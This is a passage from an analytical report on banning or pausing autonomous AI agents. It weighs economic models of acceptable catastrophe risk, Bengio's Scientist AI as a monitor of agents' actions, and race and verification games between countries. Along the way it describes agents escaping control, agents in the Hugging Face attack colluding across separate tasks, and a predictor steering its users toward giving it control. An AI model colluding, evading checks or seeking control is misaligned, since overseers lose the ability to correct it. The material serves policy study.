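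Governments also spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations, which is one defence of Bostrom, but this doesn't show that people are indifferent to extinction. Even a modest concern for the future changes the result. In the example with an initial danger of 50%, if people would give up a tenth of their expected life for the sake of future generations, they would wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the danger at launch would be 7% instead of 19%.

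Haggstrom also thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom makes some allowance for this reluctance. He accepts that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so in one version of his analysis each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. This makes the waits longer, but not dramatically. He also argues that grandparents who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by young people who want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

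Neither adjustment deals with consent, which Bostrom's paper does not discuss. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair answer to the charge that he ignored consent, but it leaves open who should decide.

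The model also compares only averages, so it ignores how gains and losses are distributed. Suppose superintelligence killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, two more than without it, so the model would favor launching. Bostrom allows this reading, since he writes that the danger can stand for the expected share of people who die. He also argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. That holds only if they would receive the treatments, and he sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

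Finally, the case for hurrying depends on the cure for ageing. If people gained 20 years of life instead of a cure, the acceptable danger would fall from 97% to 33%. A cure found without superintelligence would also weaken the case, since fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom agrees, and calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would do less harm than waiting ten does now. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so his main results compare superintelligence with a world in which medicine does not advance.

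### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom's *k* is an assumption about how fast research makes AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models where that safety comes from and what customers lose while researchers produce it.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan divides the hazard from advanced AI into two parts. State hazard comes from using a model of a given ability, and it accumulates for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose behavior nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far ability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

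Suppose that using the current model adds 0.01 of hazard a month, and that moving to the next model adds 0.10. If the move takes five months, the total hazard is 0.15, giving a 14% chance of catastrophe (1 − e⁻⁰·¹⁵). If it takes 20 months, the total is 0.30 and the chance is 26%. Slowing down raises the risk because people use a dangerous model for longer and still face the same hazard from moving to the next one. But if safety research in the extra time reduces all the hazard to a quarter, the total is 0.075 and the chance is 7%.

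In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces state and step hazard by the same proportion, and it keeps protecting later models. A company divides its computing between customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. A regulator makes two promises about the result:

- A **risk ceiling** limits the hazard in any month.
- A **deadline** limits how late any advance may arrive, because a rival could otherwise overtake the company.

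The regulator has to make both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research is. Gan tests the promises on a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so the company has 30 months in total.

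Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. If research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months would not be enough, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

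Gan then describes a policy that keeps both if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. For a year, the company stops making its models more capable and puts all its computing into safety. It then follows the original 18-month path. By then its computing has quadrupled, so it can do the same research with an eighth of its computing instead of half and use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the company proceeds at full speed.

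Customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because the services grow so quickly that most of their value comes in the later years. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, a version with smaller losses would also leave an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the services over five years, including about half of those they would have received in the first two years.

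All these figures are judgments rather than estimates. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, whereas surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5% to 10%. Gan used another of the group's judgments to set the productivity of safety research, so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the danger from 75% to 40%. The model can't show that a pause would work, because its results depend on an assumption about how well one would work. It is more useful for working out what a regulator would have to measure, such as the productivity of safety research. If that research achieved nothing, one of the slower policies would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

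Gan also reaches a different conclusion from Bostrom about when to pause. If everything researchers learn from early models also protects later ones, a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning and leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe. If half of the early knowledge goes out of date and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%, so pausing too early does fairly little harm in this scenario.

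A company could also make its models safer without delaying them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that moving computing power from serving customers to safety research would reduce the danger from 75% to 51% without changing the date of any advance. If the danger at full speed were 25%, the same policy would reduce it to 14%.

### How much danger is faster growth worth?

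Gan reports lost services and danger separately, without weighing one against the other. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) compares them by asking how much people would pay for an extra year of life. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts average annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

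Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If a year of life is initially worth six times people's annual consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, so the AI is worth using at first. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and extra life more. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the 10% gain.

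How long they should continue depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich and carry a 33% chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster, as many economists consider more realistic, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

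If the danger is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12% from the beginning, and people should never use the AI. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the recommendation from 40 years of use to a permanent ban. Jones calls both percentages completely made up, and nobody has good enough evidence to show which is closer to the truth.

In a second model, extinction is a one-time risk at the start. If satisfaction levels off as wealth grows, people should accept at most a 4.9% risk in return for 10% growth, and even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to 29%, because longer life loses its value more slowly than extra money does and directly offsets the years that extinction might take away.

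This helps explain why Bostrom would accept so much danger. In both models, the case for going ahead depends far more on a forecast about medicine than on economic growth, yet nobody has measured any effect of agents on how quickly patients get new medicines. Both models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable danger.

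Jones's models include no safety research, so the only choice in them is whether to use the AI. He acknowledges that waiting might be best while research lowers the danger, and that his calculation would apply once nobody could lower it further.

### Gradual adoption

A society can also adopt a technology gradually, using more of it as it learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

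Every year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 20% a year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 4%, and after ten years to about 1.5%. An industry should adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least dangerous industries therefore adopt it first, and adoption is slow until people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

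Faster progress can be a reason to go more slowly. In the model, a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the possible loss grows along with the benefit. When growth is very fast, most of the benefit lies in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of it. A company's promise of rapid progress is therefore not necessarily a reason for lawmakers to hurry.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that if regulators can't tailor taxes to each industry, they can still do some good by banning the technology in the industries where it could do the most harm, until the danger is low enough. Such a moratorium would cover particular uses, not the technology as a whole.

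The result depends on the model's assumption that people find out about a disaster just as quickly whether one industry has adopted the technology or all of them have. That may be reasonable for some misuse, which researchers can notice early. It is less reasonable for a total ban, because a decade without a disaster under a ban would be little evidence that agents are safe. The model also leaves out warnings that fall short of a disaster, such as the break-ins of 2026.

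Joshua Gans, an economist unconnected with Gan's papers, makes the opposite assumption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes his argument that people can discover some harms, such as lost jobs, only by using AI. Slowing AI down would then delay the evidence as well as the benefits. But this argument holds only if people can undo the harm after discovering it, so it supports trying out customer-service bots but is a poor reason to deploy a very capable agent to see whether it would take control.

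### Speed limits that change with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both learning by doing, as a company expands a technology, and learning by waiting, as time passes. In the model, expanding is risky because the company can't reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and either gains more than society from success or suffers less from failure.

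Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might allow a company to run 1,000 agents this year and 10,000 next year, but freeze the number if tests reveal a new danger. The limit can start at zero, so a moratorium that is lifted when the evidence meets a set condition is one version of it.

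The limit works because the regulator can learn from the company's choices. A company that wants to expand faster than the limit may simply be ignoring harm to others, so the limit stops it, but one that chooses to go slower has probably seen bad news, and the regulator gains by letting it hold back. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst case, whatever the company knows and however its interests differ from society's within the range they consider. (This is narrower than maximin, because they still assign a probability to the technology being harmful.) They also prove that, among policies with that guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

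They do not calculate what the limit on AI agents should be. To set one, a regulator would have to estimate the danger and the benefit itself, and measure how far each company had expanded. But their result does count against limits that don't change as people learn more. The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the draft international agreement would be adaptive only if the council revised it as evidence came in.

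### Which assumptions decide the answer

In these models, a permanent ban is the best option only when the danger is high and waiting does not reduce it. In most other cases, the case for waiting depends on how quickly people can learn whether agents are safe or make them safer, and nobody has measured either rate. A moratorium would therefore be harder to justify if it stopped safety researchers from studying capable models, because that would slow both kinds of progress.

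| Model | Towards a permanent ban | Towards a delay | Towards no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-period example** | Danger above 13%, and nothing to learn by waiting | A good chance of learning the truth during the ban | Danger below 7%, or below 13% with nothing to learn |
| **Bostrom** | Near-certain catastrophe that research can't make less likely | High danger that falls at a moderate pace; concern for future people; a cure for ageing from another source | Low danger, or research too slow to help; a cure for ageing only from superintelligence |
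| **Gan** | A strict risk ceiling, no deadline, and safety research that achieves nothing | Productive safety research that also protects later models | Safety research that achieves nothing, if development will continue anyway |
| **Jones** | Danger of 2% a year; money that quickly loses its value | Not modeled, though waiting may help if research lowers the danger | Danger of 1% a year or less; AI that lengthens lives |
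| **Acemoglu and Lensman** | None; every industry adopts eventually unless disaster strikes | Damage that grows with ability and is hard to reverse | Small or reversible damage |
| **Koh and Sanguanmoo** | Evidence of danger that never improves | Useful evidence that arrives with time | Strong evidence of safety, or evidence that comes only from use at a small scale |

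## Could AI without autonomy supply the same benefits?

Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions but does not act to pursue goals. If it could do most of the useful work that agents do, a ban on agents would sacrifice few benefits, so even a small danger could justify it. One of the most detailed plans for such AI comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the 2024 proposal to forbid long-term planning agents.

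### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a design they call Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and a wide range of possible actions. Their design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals and allows little more than reporting probabilities. It would work as follows:

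1. Developers rewrite the training text so that each claim has a source. "The Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote on this website that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false.
2. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. Simple theories start with an advantage, because every extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its initial probability.
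3. An inference machine answers a question by working out how likely the answer is under each theory and averaging the results.
4. The system reports the probability and keeps no memory of the question.

Suppose a chemist asks whether a compound will lower blood pressure. One theory has a 60% probability of being true and implies an 80% chance of success. A rival theory has a 40% probability and implies a 10% chance. The answer is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10%, or 52%. A system that adopted only the more likely theory would estimate 80% and be overconfident. The aim is calibration, which means that events the system rates at 52% happen about 52% of the time.

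Adding sources to the text matters because people write to persuade, entertain and deceive. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns to imitate them may pick up their aims as well as their facts. Developers would also never reward the system for what happens after it answers, so it would have no reason to flatter users for their approval and would lack the long-term reward that, in Cohen's argument, gives an agent a motive to take control.

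A predictor might still influence events by making its forecasts come true. If it announced that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. Bengio's team would therefore ask the predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to hypothetical questions about the system's own predictions is an open problem.

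### A tool for science and a check on agents

In research, Scientist AI would suggest experiments and people would carry them out. A separate program would look for experiments likely to reveal which theory is right. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that would succeed 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other yields 0.53 bits on average, about half the information needed to settle the question. One that would succeed 60% of the time under both yields no information. People would add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

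The same system could check an agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose a company forbids its agent to harm customers, and the agent proposes deleting 5,000 old accounts. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the deletion counts as harm under at least one plausible meaning of the word, and block it if that chance exceeded a limit set by the company. Bengio and colleagues accept that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That condition is demanding because the agent may come from a company with far more money and computing power than the checker's developer.

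A good scientific predictor would strengthen the case for a ban, because banning agents would then mean giving up fewer benefits. A reliable check on agents would weaken that case, since there would be less need to ban them.

### What LawZero has published and tested

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* That August, LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named drug discovery as a possible use of its work (LawZero, 2025). It received computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026 (LawZero, 2026), and in September it announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

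Its main result so far is a theorem that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar error scores, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

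They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and it would take 100 harmful replies to each of 100 healthy users to make them all severely ill. The predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

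That number is only an illustration, as they point out, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration does. A predictor with a blind spot for a certain kind of manipulation might approve all 10,000 replies, and the share of dangerous predictors could then be close to the share with that blind spot. Nobody can directly calculate *R* or *C*. Testers could show that *R* is too high by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove that *R* is low.

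The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse or any agent someone builds from the predictor, and the method for rewriting the training text is unfinished. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

There is much less experimental evidence. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experiment, which found that existing language models could detect, often with perfect accuracy, when someone disturbed their internal activity. That may help researchers find out whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the check on agents.

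Narrower systems, such as the programs that predict protein shapes, are the best evidence so far that science can advance without agents. They have been very useful to biologists, but they do not show that one predictor could help with every science.

### Services and limited tools

Other proposals would allow more autonomy than Bengio's. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited job. One service might design a bridge, another test the design and a third estimate the price. People would choose the project and approve the result. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could keep improving without anyone building a single agent to run everything. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a post in which he says the importance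 of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for this model, because OpenAI had given its agents separate exercises and they worked together anyway. Dividing work into small jobs protects people only if the parts can't combine in ways nobody planned.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that people can get most of what they want from tools that lack at least one of these. A driverless taxi is highly autonomous but can only drive. A protein predictor is extremely good at one task and takes no actions.

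Aguirre's approach would allow both, including the taxis, whose benefits researchers have measured best. A coding agent that runs on a leading model is harder to allow, because the model is capable and general and the agent may work alone for hours. Its developer could keep it legal by making it wait for approval, but a customer might be able to increase its autonomy again.

### Why tools might not stay tools

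*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that companies build agents because customers want them. Someone who asks a predictor how to repair a program still has to do the repair themselves. This explains why few companies would choose to sell only predictors, but it isn't an argument against a law that applies to every company.

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that only provides information will be less intelligent than an agent as well as less useful, because an agent can choose which data to collect and which calculations to spend more time on. For example, suppose a learner has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is above some other number. A learner who chooses the questions needs at most ten, while one whose questions are picked at random needs about 1,500 on average.

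Bengio's design could keep much of this advantage. A predictor can identify the best next question and leave a person to ask it, so the learner still needs only ten questions, though each takes longer. For calculations, Fornasiere and colleagues would let the part that generates ideas explore freely, even if some of its arguments are misleading, because the neutral part checks them. But that freedom could reintroduce agent-like behavior, and the check works only if the neutral part detects bad arguments. AI companies also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which suggests they find it valuable. A pure predictor might therefore be less capable, though nobody knows by how much.

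People can also turn a predictor into an agent with a short program:

1. Ask the predictor what a skilled person would do next to reach a goal.
2. Carry out the answer automatically.
3. Add the result to the next question and repeat.

The program around the predictor has a memory, even though the predictor itself still has none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, and LawZero is now researching its own agentic extensions. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and block questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Such a filter would also block useful questions about agents, such as how parents will react to a vaccination campaign, which a health official needs to know when planning one.

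A predictor's advice might lead people to give the predictor more control. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical AI that looks for the best plan using all its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A factory manager who asks how to reduce delays might get the honest answer that the software should place the orders itself. Even if the manager refuses, a competitor may accept the same advice.

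Better tools could also make later agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that if developers improve planning tools while agents remain rare, the first influential agents will have excellent planners to use. This is a particular problem for a moratorium, because agents might become far more capable as soon as it ended. The post considers speeding up agents and slowing down tools instead, but that would bring the danger sooner and delay some of the safest benefits.

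### One drug project, done two ways

The British research funding agency ARIA has begun experimenting with AI in science. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that propose hypotheses, design and run experiments in automated laboratories, and use the results to start the cycle again. ARIA sees potential for "massive acceleration" but only early signs of it so far.

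Suppose one company gives a drug project to an agent that controls such a laboratory, while another uses the same equipment with a predictor and human staff. Making and testing a batch of molecules takes 14 days at both companies. The staff need four more days per batch to order the molecules, check the results and prepare the next questions. These figures are invented.

| Step | Predictor with staff | Agent | Time lost |
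|---|---|---|---|
| **Read earlier research and choose a target** | 30 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| **Score a million possible molecules** | 3 days | 3 days | None |
| **Make and test 20 batches** | 360 days | 280 days | 80 days |
| **Test for safety in animals** | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| **Run trials in people and get approval** | 8 years | 8 years | None |

The staff lose time only when someone has to read, decide or place an order, not while a computer scores molecules or volunteers take the drug. Patients get the drug 105 days later, after about ten years of work either way. If the drug saves 2,000 lives a year, about 575 people die because of the delay.

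Most of this delay comes from people doing the work rather than approving it. If software prepared each batch and a person spent half a day approving it, the total delay for the 20 batches would be 10 days instead of 80. A law that required approval would therefore do much less harm here than one that required people to carry out each step.

The result also depends on how well the predictor chooses molecules. If it needed 30 batches instead of 20, the total delay would rise from 105 days to 285. Gwern's claim that agents learn better could therefore matter more than the hours staff spend on each batch. Companies could test this by giving the same early-stage project to both kinds of system and counting the batches each one needs.

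Faster laboratories would make autonomy more valuable. If robots finished a batch in two days, the agent would need 40 days for 20 batches and the staff would need 120. The delay for one drug would still be 80 days at this stage, but the agent could complete three such searches in the time the staff needed for one. The extra searches would help patients only if companies could also run more trials.

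### Which benefits would remain

The table below applies the same reasoning to other uses. It assumes that a predictor is about as knowledgeable as an agent and that people act on the predictor's answers.

| Use | What people could keep | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| **New medicines** | Most of the benefit | Months per drug, or more if the predictor learns less well |
| **Biology** | Most discoveries from existing data | Some speed in searching |
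| **Finding security flaws** | Much of the analysis | The ability to check many systems at once |
| **Mathematics** | Suggestions and checks of each step | Searches with too many steps for people to direct |
| **Software and freelance work** | Drafts and advice | Much of the working time that agents save |
| **Driverless taxis** | Nothing | The whole benefit, if the ban covered them |

Apart from taxis, the largest losses would be in money, working time and mathematical knowledge. This weakens the argument that banning agents would cause many deaths by holding back medicine, but only if a good enough predictor exists. Until one does, people would have to use ordinary chatbots that have no tools for taking action. These chatbots can already help a chemist, though developers trained them with methods that Bengio wants to avoid.

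Some bans could also forbid the substitute. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would leave Scientist AI legal because the system does not write and run its own code. But S. 5493 could cover it, because the bill's pause depends on how much computing went into training, whether or not a system acts. The bill's ban on systems that greatly accelerate AI research might also apply, because one of the main uses Bengio intends for Scientist AI is helping people design safer superintelligence.

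## Would a ban hold, and what happens if it does not?

A country that bans capable agents while others keep building them gives up the benefits but removes only part of the danger. An agent that escaped control abroad could still break into the computer systems of the country's hospitals and power stations, and if it caused human extinction, the ban would have protected nobody. The value of a ban therefore depends on which other countries adopt it and how long they keep to it.

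### How a ban could fail

Chinese companies are the closest rivals to the American leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best commercial products with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level an American product had reached 93 days earlier. The gap is wider for hacking skills, at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that figure on GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese.

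These figures apply while China can learn from American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask instead what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers owe some of their models' ability to smuggled chips, spying and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If American companies stopped making stronger models, their rivals would soon have nothing newer to copy. Scher and colleagues judge that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes 12 months, also a judgment, on the grounds that a follower gets less help from the leader as it catches up.

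Developers could also move by opening offices in another country and copying their models to computers there. Their data centers are harder to move, but they could rent chips abroad. People at home could still use the agents over the internet unless their government blocked access, so the country with the ban would lose jobs and tax revenue and keep much of the danger. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want every country to join. They expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

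A ban also cannot recall open-weight models after their release. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's files on 4 November, and anyone with enough hardware can connect the model to tools and run it as an agent. A ban would come too late to stop agents about as capable as the best American products of early September, though it could still prevent stronger ones.

Training the same model in secret takes less computing as researchers find more efficient algorithms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year, and estimates that the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ operations. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, after about two and a half years of sixfold annual improvement, or more than six and a half years of twofold improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for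 AI Benchmarks* (2025) also compared individual models directly and found reductions from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

Small projects may gain less from better algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that ten years of better algorithms might cut the computing needed for runs of about 10¹⁶ operations by only a factor of 20, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 for the field. But such runs are a million times smaller than the smallest that the draft agreement would monitor, so this result offers little reassurance about hidden runs large enough to matter. A ban on research would do more to slow the fall in computing needs, if governments could enforce it.

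### Would two rivals choose to stop?

Opponents of a moratorium often argue that a country does better to keep developing AI, whatever its rival does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, which harms both countries. A winner that paused runs no such risk.

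The result depends mainly on two numbers:

- The **winner's advantage**, *W*, is 0 if the loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the loser gets nothing.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence**, *C*, is the harm to each country, measured against the benefit of winning safely, which counts as 1.

Let *p* be a country's chance of winning, *s* its own safety level and *r* its rival's. Safety is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The country's average payoff is then

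*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

The first half covers the cases in which the country wins, and the second half covers those in which its rival wins. If two equally capable countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its odds are multiplied by a factor that depends on how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues illustrate two levels of uncertainty. At the lower level, the factor is about 4.5, which raises the racing country's chance of winning to 82%.

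Suppose the loser gets nothing and *C* is 5. A country that races against a pausing rival can expect 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, compared with 0.5 if it pauses too. The table gives one country's payoffs for three values of *C*.

| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **It races, its rival pauses** | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| **It pauses, its rival races** | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
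| **Both race** | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| **Its best choice** | Race, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is 1, both countries race and get 0.28 each, although both would get 0.50 if they paused. Opponents of a moratorium predict this outcome. Once *C* passes about 1.6, a country does better by pausing if its rival pauses, so a moratorium can hold if each trusts the other to pause. Above about 8.9, a country does better by pausing even if its rival races.

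A government that considered human extinction much worse than coming second would probably put *C* well above 1.6. But it would also have to believe in the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. At a 5% risk, the lower threshold rises from 1.6 to 2.9. It falls to 0.8 if the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, because there is less to gain from winning.

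When one country is well ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader should pause, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The follower should race, because cutting corners is its best hope of winning. So even when pausing is the leader's best choice, it may not stop the follower from racing.

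A "pause" in this game is also temporary. If both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence eventually, and does it safely. The result therefore supports a moratorium that ends once people know how to proceed safely. It is little evidence for or against the permanent ban in S. 5493, under which nobody would ever receive the winner's benefit.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at the Future of Life Institute, think governments are becoming more afraid of losing control. They mostly cite government actions from 2023 and 2024, including the first international summit on AI safety and the creation of AI safety institutes. Since then, President Trump has opposed international controls on AI, so the trend is less clear than they suggest.

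### How inspectors would check

In the middle column of the table, each country wants to pause only if the other does, so each needs to know what the other is doing. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on the fact that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which only a few suppliers can make. Verification would work as follows:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.
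2. Inspectors track new chips from the factory so that nobody can smuggle them away.
3. Owners move all but small groups of chips into monitored facilities.
4. Inspectors with physical access check whether the chips there are running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. Engineers would later build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips, which would reduce the need for inspections.
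5. Officials interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to find out whether anyone is doing forbidden research.

Inspectors would have to find fairly small stockpiles of chips. If each Nvidia H100 chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, a thousand of them could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which is little for a government or a large company. Developers might also learn to split one training run among many small sites, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this could make verification much harder. It recommends starting work on inspection methods early, because some take years to develop and governments may not have that long if they wait for a catastrophe.

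Research is harder to monitor than chips because a new algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper. Inspectors could look for the effects of research by measuring how good models are, for example by their pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more useful, or more dangerous, without changing its pretraining loss.

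Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets and that the United States would give up its lead. They think the agreement they wrote in 2025 would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it then, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

### How long the checks would work

Gan calculates how long two rivals would keep to a pause that each could secretly break. In the main example, the leader is six months ahead and both countries stop, but both continue to acquire chips. If the follower secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it would have more computing power. The leader's visible advantage would be the same after two years, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover the cheating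 and respond.

To work out when a country would gain by cheating, Gan assigns it a payoff of 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and the race resumes. If *q* is the chance of getting caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which is less than 2.5 when *q* is above 32%. Inspectors need to work harder to keep *q* that high as the time they have to discover cheating shrinks. Each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will leave the agreement once monitoring costs more than that. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

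| Change to the example | Months for which both would comply |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | None |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Computing doubles every three months instead of six** | 10.9 |
| **Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it** | 25.5 |
| **The follower has as much computing as the leader** | None |

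Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the stopped leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. The deadline therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it to disable its rival's computers.

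But the shrinking time to respond is a serious problem for an agreement that may have to last decades. The draft agreement would partly address this by putting new chips under inspection. A cheat could then use only the chips it had hidden, unless it seized the monitored ones, which everyone would notice.

### Could a pause make things worse?

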